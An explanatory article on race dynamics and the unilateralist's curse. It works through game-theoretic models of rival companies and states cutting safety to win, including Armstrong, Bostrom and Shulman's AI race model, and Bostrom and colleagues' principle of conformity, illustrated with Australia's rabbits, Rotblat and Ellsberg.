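# Race dynamics: how one actor's risk-taking can endanger everyone, in open science and AI

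## How one actor can put everyone at risk

Race dynamics are the pressures that lead competing laboratories, companies or states to accept dangers they would avoid if they had no rivals. They are part of a wider problem, in which one actor can endanger everyone and those who would rather hold back cannot prevent it. This can happen even without competition. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner near Geelong in south-eastern Australia, had rabbits sent from his family's land in England so that he could hunt them. Twenty-four arrived at his estate, Barwon Park, and by 1865 he reported having killed 20,000 there. Their descendants spread at about 100 kilometres a year, faster than any other introduced mammal on record, and rabbits still cost Australian farming an estimated $200 million a year.

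Austin was not the first person to bring rabbits to Australia. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, count more than 90 earlier importations, of which at least 30% ended in a release. Those animals were mostly tame breeds, and they died out or stayed where they were. Austin's is the only recorded release of wild rabbits on the mainland. When Alves and colleagues compared the genes of 62 mainland rabbits, 57 fell into a single group, whose ancestry they traced to the part of England where Austin's family caught his. Many other landowners could presumably have sent for wild rabbits, and none is recorded as doing so in the seventy years before Austin, but one release was enough to start the invasion. Austin reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm", and the earlier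 releases gave him reason to think so.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the rabbits as an example of a unilateralist situation, in which any single member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, whatever the others want. The definition also covers blocking an action, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution that the rest support. Restraint achieves little unless everyone shows it, because the country gets rabbits even if only one landowner in 100 releases them.

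Austin got to hunt the rabbits, but most of the losses fell on other people. According to the Australian National University, the sheep farmer James Cudmore reported in the early 1880s that rabbits had cut his wool clip by 80%. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the one who takes the action an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) lists externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. People can knowingly go ahead with a harmful action because most of the harm falls on others. Austin seems not to have foreseen the harm at all, though he also had less reason than his neighbours to think hard about it.

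### Two companies and a shortcut

Austin had no rivals trying to release rabbits before him. A race adds that pressure, since it is a contest in which finishing first brings a large reward and taking less care makes an actor faster. Researchers usually analyse races with game theory, the study of how the choices of several agents combine to produce outcomes. *Game Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that none of the agents may have intended those outcomes.

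The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies are developing the same technology. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test its product properly or rush. The first to finish wins a prize worth 10. A company that rushes always beats one that tests, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A tested product is safe, but a winner that rushed causes a disaster with probability *p*. If that happens, there is no prize and each company loses 10.

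Suppose that *p* is 0.2. If both companies test, each has a half chance of winning 10, so its expected payoff is 5. If only one rushes, it is certain to finish first. It wins 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 10 with probability 0.2, so its expected payoff is 8 − 2 = 6. Its careful rival has no chance of the prize and still loses 10 if there is a disaster, so its expected payoff is −2. If both rush, each is as likely to be the winner (6) as the loser (−2), so its expected payoff is 2.

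| Payoff to one company, *p* = 0.2 | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 5 | −2 |
| It rushes | 6 | 2 |

A company does better by rushing whether its rival tests (6 rather than 5) or rushes (2 rather than −2). Both companies therefore rush, and each gets 2 instead of the 5 it would have got if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the name comes from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other.

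Both companies rushing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. If one company switched to testing, its payoff would fall from 2 to −2. Both companies testing is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by rushing instead.

In the same table, a company that rushes against a careful rival gains 1 but imposes an externality on the rival, which loses 7. Five of those 7 come from the rival's lost chance at the prize, which a faster competitor would take from it in any industry. The other 2 are the rival's share of the expected loss from a disaster. The table leaves out people who own neither company, so it understates the harm a rushed product does to society.

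### When trust is enough

The companies' best choice depends heavily on *p*. Against a rival that tests, rushing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 10 − 20*p*, which is more than the 5 from testing only if *p* is below 0.25. Against a rival that rushes, rushing is worth 5 − 15*p* and testing is worth −10*p*, so rushing is better by 5 − 5*p*, which is positive for any *p* below 1. Testing no longer protects anyone once the rival has rushed, because a rushed product will finish first whatever the company does, with the same chance of disaster. The company's choice then affects only who gets the prize.

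Above 0.25, a company wants to test if it expects its rival to test, and to rush if it expects its rival to rush. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both companies test and one where both rush, and both companies prefer the first.

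Trust is enough in an assurance game, but companies may need a lot of it. Let *q* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival testing. Given the payoffs, the company should test only if *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(3*p*). If *p* is 0.3, it must be about 78% sure that its rival will test. The threshold falls to 50% when *p* is 0.4 and about 33% when *p* is 0.5. So when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.4, a company that has no idea what its rival will do, and therefore sets *q* at 0.5, should still rush, even though both would be better off testing and neither would have any reason to break a pact to test.

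When *p* is below 0.25, trust doesn't help, because even a company certain that its rival would be careful would gain by rushing. Only a penalty or an enforceable agreement changes the result, and the penalty need not be large. With *p* at 0.2, a fine of more than 1 for rushing makes testing the better choice against a careful rival, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. A fine of more than 4 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does.

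Oddly, then, a more dangerous technology can be easier to agree about. A worse disaster can also make agreement easier. If each company loses *L* in a disaster instead of 10, the dividing line between the two games is at *p* = 5/(10 + *L*). When the loss is nine times the prize, the line drops from 0.25 to 0.05.

### Which game the developers of AI are in

Much of the debate about slowing AI is about whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. It often concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics of a moratorium describe something close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China might both be better off stopping, but each would gain by carrying on, so neither will stop. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies that the case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes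 that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might go to war to prevent it, and losing control of such a system would also threaten the state that built it. A state that cares most about its own survival should then prefer mutual restraint, and should race only if it expects the other side to race. That is an assurance game, and the paper concludes that states lack a way to verify each other's restraint.

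Their argument ranks the payoffs but doesn't measure them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause, to find how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a state to pause. It assumes, based on expert surveys, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state has a lower threshold for pausing if its rival pauses and a higher one for pausing even if its rival races. If both states judge the harm to be below the lower threshold, the only stable outcome is a race. If they judge it to be between the two, the outcome depends on trust. If they judge it to be above the higher threshold, both pause without needing any assurance about the other.

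Unconditional restraint has no counterpart in the two-company example, because a company that tests while its rival rushes is certain to lose. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a careful state with a big enough lead may still finish first, so its care still reduces the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar three-part result for two firms that can change speed at any time and would both stop earning profits after a disaster. At low risk, the firms only race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or pace, meaning they limit how fast their capabilities advance. At high risk, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed.

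None of this settles where AI lies. Roussel and colleagues write that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, and that what counts is the danger as governments perceive it. By the formula for the two companies, a 15% risk produces an assurance game once each player would lose more than about 23 in a disaster, or a little over twice the prize. That condition is trivially true for someone who thinks of the worst outcome as human extinction, but not for someone who thinks of it as an expensive accident.

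Verbal descriptions of a risk are a poor guide to its payoffs. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match entries from a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The model classified 604 of the 1,612 entries as involving real strategic interaction between several actors, and matched each of those to three games on average. Cobben and colleagues had asked for every plausible match, which partly explains the average. Still, a short description of rival developers can usually be read equally well as a story about temptation or about mistrust.

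### Disagreement and rivalry

In the two-company example, both companies know *p* and agree about the danger, but they rush anyway to win the prize. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman were the first to model this kind of rivalry for AI, with teams that skimp on safety to win. The unilateralist's curse has a different cause. In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, all the actors want only the common good, but they differ in their estimates of whether an action serves it, so the one who most overestimates the benefit acts.

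The two cases need different remedies. Pooling evidence may persuade an over-optimistic scientist not to publish a dangerous result, but it would not stop two companies at *p* = 0.2, because they already agree on the facts. Taking away the prize would stop the companies, but not a scientist who publishes because they believe it will save lives.

Real cases tend to mix the two. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first he told no one. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat acted for what he took to be the public good, but his decision rested on a judgement about a race, and he later came to think he had overestimated the German threat. Austin's case is mixed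 in a different way, because he misjudged the harm and also had a private interest in the hunting.

Disagreement can also start a race that most of the participants do not want. Suppose the first company believes that *p* is 0.1 and the second believes that it is 0.4. The first thinks it should rush whatever the second does. The second would test if the first did, but it can work out that the first will rush. By its own estimate, it can then expect −4 from testing and −1 from rushing, so it rushes too, even though it considers the outcome worse than never having entered the contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this variant as a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, in which only one player, here the more optimistic company, needs to prefer defection in every case.

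People propose different responses depending on which cause they think matters more. Bostrom and colleagues think an actor who could go ahead alone should give weight to the judgement of the others. Some AI developers argue that it is safest for a careful company to stay in front. Advocates of openness expect wide publication to protect the public better than secrecy, and supporters of binding agreements doubt that any actor will keep behaving well unless its rivals face the same limits.

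## When well-meaning actors disagree, the most optimistic one decides

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a future in which any of the twenty most technologically advanced countries could lower the Earth's average temperature by releasing sulphate particles high in the atmosphere. Each country considers whether this would serve the common good. Nineteen decide against it, one decides in favour, and the planet cools by almost 1°C. The country that went ahead had the highest estimate of the benefits, but it need not have been selfish or a worse judge of the evidence than the rest.

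### How the danger grows with the number of actors

In their model, *N* actors can each take an action whose true value to everyone is *V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Nobody knows *V*. Each actor sees *V* plus a random error, and acts if the sum is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too high as too low. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is below *x*. A harmful action then looks harmful to any given actor with probability *F*(−*V*). Everyone holds back only if it looks harmful to all *N* of them, so the probability that someone goes ahead is

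1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). *F*(1) is about 0.841, so a single actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead rises quickly as more actors join.

| Number of actors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone takes the harmful action | 16% | 29% | 49.9% | 58% | 82% | 97% |

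By Bostrom and colleagues' formula, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead passes 50% with five actors, though they write that it takes four. If the action is more harmful, it takes more actors to reach the same chance. When *V* is −2, a single actor goes ahead about 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one does is 11% with five actors, 37% with twenty and 90% with a hundred.

A group is less likely than a single actor to miss a good action. If *V* is 1, a single actor would miss the opportunity 16% of the time, but five actors miss it only when all five underestimate it badly enough to reject it, which happens about once in 10,000 times. So the group leans towards acting even though none of its members does. Optimism among the members raises the risk further, but the curse occurs without it.

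This problem resembles the winner's curse in economics. When several firms bid for the same oil field, the one that most overestimates its value tends to win, and so tends to pay too much. More bidders make a large overestimate more likely. The winning firm bears the loss from its own mistake, whereas in a unilateralist situation one actor's mistake harms everyone.

A larger group can have better information and still make a worse decision when its most optimistic member decides. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, a larger group's overall view is more likely to be right, provided that its members are right more often than not and make independent mistakes. The curse, however, depends on the highest individual estimate. With *V* at −1, the average of five estimates is above zero only about 1% of the time, but the highest is typically about 0.16. With twenty estimates, the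 average is almost never above zero, but the highest is typically about 0.87.

### Vetoes

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one actor can block an action. If an action is worth 1 and five actors must all agree to it, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will wrongly refuse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld will release the god Baldr only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. A more practical example is a treaty that takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that some Security Council vetoes reflect both national interest and honest disagreement about the common good. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would impede peace talks.

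Requiring unanimity is therefore a poor remedy for the unilateralist's curse, because it replaces a bias towards acting with an equal bias against it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post about groups that campaign for AI systems which may deserve moral consideration, gives the example of ten organisations that each misjudge a difficult question 10% of the time. If any one of them can start a campaign alone, a harmful one goes ahead about 65% of the time. That falls to 26% if two must agree, and to 7% if three must. Requiring all ten to agree would almost rule out the harmful campaign, but at the same error rate it would also block a good one 65% of the time.

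### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They call this the principle of conformity, and it applies to blocking as well as acting. They describe three ways to comply with it.

The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. In theory this should be enough, because Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know each other's conclusions, can't go on disagreeing. But real people start from different beliefs, and often still disagree after a thorough briefing. They also may not know who else is in a position to act. And sometimes telling the others is itself dangerous, as when scientists disagree about whether to reveal how to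 make a weapon.

An actor can also correct for the curse on its own, by judging the action as if its own estimate were the highest. Its choice makes a difference only if everyone else has declined, because if someone else is going to act anyway, holding back changes nothing. And if everyone else has declined, they have probably seen less favourable evidence. Sensible bidders at auctions reason in the same way and bid less than they think the item is worth.

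How much caution this requires depends on the number of actors. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this for a case where *V* is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so good and bad actions are equally likely before anyone estimates *V*. The errors have the same distribution, and the actors all know this, know how many of them there are and follow the same rule. Each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four.

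Two steps explain the figure of 0.54. In this example, estimates vary as much because of error as because of real differences in value, so an actor that knows only its own estimate should halve it, from 0.54 to 0.27. The other actor's estimate was below 0.54, and this further evidence lowers the expected value from 0.27 to zero.

The right threshold is even higher if the other actor ignores the curse. A careless actor goes ahead on any positive estimate, so if it held back, its estimate must have been negative. That is stronger evidence against acting than restraint by a careful actor, which shows only that its estimate was below 0.54. A careful actor paired with a careless one should therefore wait for an estimate of about 0.84. Its caution also achieves less, because the careless actor may go ahead anyway.

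Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do such calculations, or that the value of a real decision can often be expressed as a single number. So they also suggest that actors keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that takes the choice away from the most optimistic member will help, even one that lets only the tallest person able to act decide. As a more practical option, they suggest deferring to laws and customs that discourage acting alone, such as scientific journals' screening of dangerous papers, as long as the curse would be lifted if everyone deferred. Where no suitable institution exists, the actors could create one, as biologists did with the Asilomar moratorium on some genetic research, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each could act only if it expects that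 a majority would vote in favour.

The paper compares several of these rules by the average payoff to five actors. The probabilities below follow from the same assumptions.

| Rule that all five actors follow | Harmful action taken (*V* = −1) | Good action missed (*V* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| Each acts only above the best threshold, about 1.14 | 8% | 5% |
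| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All share their information and act on the average | 1% | 1% |

Even the tallest-decides rule removes most of the danger, although it ignores four of the five estimates. Most of the harm evidently comes from letting the highest estimate win, and much less from a shortage of information. Bostrom and colleagues find that this rule does almost as well as the threshold, and that majority voting comes close to what actors who knew the true value would achieve. But all these rules except unrestrained action miss some good opportunities, so an actor who thinks delay is very harmful might reasonably object.

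A real vote requires deciding who can take part. Restricting it to those able to act is simple, but it leaves out everyone who thought the action was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. Three actors could also vote two to one for something that would affect millions of people, almost all of whom oppose it. But Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result, since it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom itself.

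### Actors who allow for the curse

In the basic model, the actors don't consider what the others' silence might mean. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a blog post that applies earlier work on juries by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, examines what happens if they do. In another example it borrows from Bostrom and colleagues, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must each decide whether to publish. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad on balance, and each scientist independently forms an impression that is right with a fixed probability.

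Suppose five scientists each form an impression of whether publication would be good. Their impressions are right 75% of the time, and each intends to publish if hers is favourable. If one has a favourable impression, her choice matters only if the other four stay silent, which they would do only if their impressions were unfavourable. With four unfavourable impressions and one favourable, the chance that publication is good is just under 4%, so she should stay silent too. But if all five reason like this, nobody publishes, whatever her impression. Their silence then reveals nothing about what they think, so each has reason to trust her own impression again.

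Scientists can reduce this risk if each one with a favourable impression publishes only with some probability. The post calculates that with fifteen scientists this probability should be about 15%. Its formulas then give a 43% chance that someone publishes when it would be harmful, compared with 99% if they all simply act on their impressions. When publishing would be beneficial, there is about an 18% chance that nobody does it. As the group grows, the chance of harmful publication levels off at about 42%. That limit depends heavily on how accurate the impressions are and how the scientists weigh the two kinds of mistake, and it can be close to 0% or 100%. The same fifteen scientists would be wrong only about 2% of the time if they took a majority vote, so talking to each other works much better than each deciding alone.

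Rules like these have a great advantage over the restraint that rival companies need, because actors who want the same thing don't need policing as long as they understand their situation. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that the best strategy identical actors can share without communicating is also a Nash equilibrium, so none of them gains by departing from it alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each company would gain by breaking a pact.

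Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people understand this in *It Only Takes One*, which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. They put scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and had members of the public play games in which everyone had the same goal but different information. In one of these games, as described in *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer replication of it, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player privately receives a hint about where the prize is and the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the hint is right. If any player chooses B, the group must open B. Otherwise it opens A.

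The best rule for everyone to follow in this game is to choose B only if the hint pointing to it is reliable enough. The threshold is 67% with two players, about 82% with five, and about 93% with twenty, regardless of the size of the prize.

Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an outcome when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. As a result, they usually acted too often, as the model of the curse predicts. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced excessive unilateral action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. It seems to help less in large groups, where it is more likely that someone will misjudge the outcome and act.

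Experience may help actors avoid this problem. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues in which firms bidding in federal auctions handled the winner's curse impressively well. But a firm that overpays finds out and can bid lower next time, whereas someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery may face that choice only once in a career.

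### Shared mistakes and unknown numbers

Real actors rarely make independent mistakes, because they read the same papers and trust the same experts. If the errors in the five-actor example have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that someone takes the harmful action falls from 58% to about 41%. If the errors are identical, the chance is 16%, the same as for one actor. Correlation weakens the curse because a group with fewer separate opinions is less likely to include an extreme one.

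Correlation between errors also weakens the remedies. Averaging the five estimates leaves a 1% chance of a mistake if the errors are independent, about 10% if their correlation is 0.5, and 16% if they are identical. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, cites a proof that majority voting can withstand a certain amount of correlation, but no voting rule can correct a mistake that everyone shares. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post that criticises the idea, imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Anything the guru favours then looks like the will of the majority, though it is one person's view. The remaining 10% may have reached the opposite conclusion in many different ways, which would be much better evidence. The commenter advises people to "think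 unilaterally, act multilaterally", since a group can benefit from pooling its opinions only if its members have formed some of their own.

Actors also may not know how many others there are. In 1939 Rotblat could only assume that physicists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. Guessing too low or too high leads to mistakes. If each of five actors thinks there is only one other and uses the threshold of 0.54, the chance that someone takes the harmful action is 27%, compared with 8% at the correct threshold. If an actor who is alone imagines four others and waits for an estimate of 1.14, more than half the time they will pass up an action whose true value is 1. Bostrom and colleagues note that the calculation can allow for uncertainty about numbers, but this makes it much more complex. An actor who defers to a law doesn't need to know how many others there are.

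The basic model assumes that everyone is equally reliable, so it is probably too optimistic. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that the actors who misjudge most often are also the most likely to go ahead wrongly, and that they may carry out the action worse than others would have. People also tend to favour their own ideas. The post adds that the curse affects timing, because if several groups agree that a campaign should start one day, the one that wants to start soonest decides when.

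### Dissidents and whistleblowers

Many people whom later generations admire did things that most of their contemporaries opposed. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decision-making on Vietnam that revealed how badly the war was going. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would apparently have had to keep quiet. They also concede that it is not clear the world would be better off if everyone had always followed the principle. The 2013 version also discusses Galileo, who it seems should have obeyed the Church under the principle, and calls this implication embarrassing.

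In reply, they suggest that history may mislead us because people remember the unilateral acts that turned out well. That is possible, but neither side has counted the cases. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a larger electorate that included the public, from whom the government was keeping the papers. The public couldn't judge documents it hadn't read, so he would have had to imagine how people would vote if they knew what was in them. This makes his leak consistent with the principle, but it also weakens the principle, because anyone tempted to act alone can probably think of some group that would approve.

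A better reply is that two biases can cancel out. If fear of punishment or respect for authority has made people too reluctant to act, the curse may have pushed the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. Suppose that timidity lowers every actor's estimate by 1 in the five-actor model. The chance that someone takes the harmful action then falls from 58% to 11%, while the group still misses the good action only 3% of the time. Timidity therefore has almost the same effect as the best threshold. If these timid actors also adopt that threshold, they will almost never take the harmful action, but they will miss the good one about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues recognised this danger in 2013, when they compared introducing their principle in such a group to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other.

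"The Unilateralist's Curse" also considers the possibility that humanity was simply lucky. A gambler can win an irrational bet, and what look like many separate bets on new ideas may have been one large bet on science that happened to turn out well. If so, the good results of past defiance are no reason to expect more of them. This explanation is hard to test, and someone could use it to defend almost any rule with a poor record.

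Much therefore depends on how strongly people are already discouraged from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressure to conform is still heavy nearly everywhere. Dissenters risk lawsuits, lost funding and missed promotions, and in some places prison or death. Most people also conform out of habit and loyalty to friends, and better ways of doing things are hard to find to begin with. The post concludes that a general rule of conformity would slow progress, and that people who want someone to hold back should give specific reasons why the action would be harmful. Bostrom and colleagues think scientists may have little or no bias left against acting alone, because science has changed since the Enlightenment and now gives prizes for originality and for being first. Neither side offers measurements, and the answer surely varies by field.

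The post's historical examples are weaker counterexamples to the theory than they seem. It names Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. The theory assumes that people share goals but differ in their estimates of the common good. Tubman and Schindler didn't share their opponents' goals, so the theory doesn't imply that they should have deferred to them. A commenter on the post makes the same objection to the examples of Galileo and Ellsberg, and adds that many officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had been involved in what the papers revealed. Ignaz Semmelweis, who had doctors wash their hands before delivering babies, is a better counterexample, since his critics presumably also wanted their patients to live. But he could try his idea in one hospital, see whether fewer women died, and stop if it didn't help.

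These cases do show that the principle could easily cause harm. People in authority nearly always say they serve the common good, and a subordinate who takes them at their word will defer too much. In 2013, Bostrom and colleagues raised a related objection, that their principle might help already powerful groups coordinate, but the published version of their paper omits it. Their example was a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as he feels like it, without considering what the others think.

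### Where existing institutions fall short

A society doesn't need every member to reason well if its institutions catch the mistakes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument and asks how often it matters in practice. He imagines a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer, along with signs of possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because it will then go through a long series of trials designed to find such problems. He thinks this even though many other researchers are searching too, which might seem to be a reason to hold back. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of these entrepreneurs are wrong, but their failures are tolerable and a few of their successes are very valuable.

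He even doubts the example of the sulphate particles. A single city might be able to afford such a project, but he thinks one would be very unlikely to go ahead over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries usually handle such problems through long, tedious negotiations, in which they share information and compare their estimates of the benefits. Those negotiations deal with the curse even if no participant has heard of it.

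Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where such protection is missing. Rare disasters are one example, because societies forget them and have little evidence for judging the risk, so estimates differ widely. He thinks scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them relied on safety reviews intended for ordinary research. Weakly regulated fields are another example. When manufacturers began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had few means of detecting or controlling pollution, so the product's designer should have taken much more care. New technologies often have no rules, and a large technology company can release one to a huge number of people before any regulator reacts. In 2016, Armstrong thought that future AI, though not the AI of the time, would combine all these problems.

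## When rivals trade safety for speed

The two companies in the earlier example were equally capable, and each could only test or rush. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams of differing capability that compete to build the first powerful AI, with each team deciding how much care to take. Much of the later work on AI races extends or disputes this model.

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

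Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much less a team gets when a rival succeeds than when it succeeds itself. The teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The larger µ is, the more ability matters compared with risk-taking. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 0.5, a gain of 1 outweighs any difference in ability, but if µ is 10, it usually doesn't change who wins.

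### How much care each team takes

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, perhaps because each gradually reduces its safety precautions as the others do the same. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because in 2013 research groups knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it gains the difference, *es*, whenever the cut turns a loss into a win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway.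 The team stops cutting when the gain, ε*es*/µ, equals the cost, ε/*n*, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take complete precautions. The same ceiling applies in the other two cases.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. Stronger teams still get higher scores in equilibrium, so a team wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (*x*/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. By cutting its safety by ε, it overtakes any rival that is stronger by less than ε/(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives *es*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*′) = *x*. The solution is proportional to *x*:

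*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

When *e* is 1, this is the same problem as bidding in a sealed auction. A team's capability corresponds to the item's value to the bidder, its score to the bid, and its safety to the profit the bidder keeps if it wins. Bidders keep less profit when they face more rivals, so a team's safety is *x*/2 with one rival and *x*/5 with four.

If every team knows every capability, only the top two matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking does not pay as long as *es* is no more than Δ, so the leader can afford

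*s* = Δ/*e*

With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. The leader still wins, but its rival is so close behind that being more careful would risk losing the race.

### Enmity and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities the teams might have to find the overall chance of disaster. If no team knows any capability, it is simply 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. If each team knows only its own, it is

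1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

as long as µ is below *en* − *e* + 1. For a larger µ it is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ). If all capabilities are public, it is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when µ is below *e*. When µ is above *e*, the formula has an extra term, (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ), because a leader that is already completely safe can't turn the rest of its lead into more safety.

| Chance of disaster when µ = 2 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
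|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. What a team gains by overtaking a rival is *es*, its enmity multiplied by the level of safety, so the more it minds losing, the more risk it will accept to win. When capabilities are public, halving enmity doubles the care a leader can take without being overtaken, until it reaches complete safety. Anything that makes defeat less painful has the same effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) treats a promise by the winner to give away part of its profits as a reduction in enmity.

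Enmity on this scale also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing 0 and a disaster −90. Losing is 10 points worse than winning, and a disaster is 100 points worse, so *e* is only 0.1. A team that hates its rival but fears disaster far more therefore has low enmity. The original model already allows a disaster to be worse than defeat whenever *e* is below 1, although Roussel and colleagues give this feature as one reason their own model is an advance. Their finding that trust can decide the outcome seems to come more from giving states only two options, racing or pausing, than from this feature.

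Additional teams usually raise the risk. If nobody knows any team's capability, a team with four rivals wins less often than a team with one, so it less often suffers from its own lack of care. But cutting safety by a small amount ε still raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. If capabilities are public, adding teams narrows the average gap between the leader and the runner-up. With µ at 2, that gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

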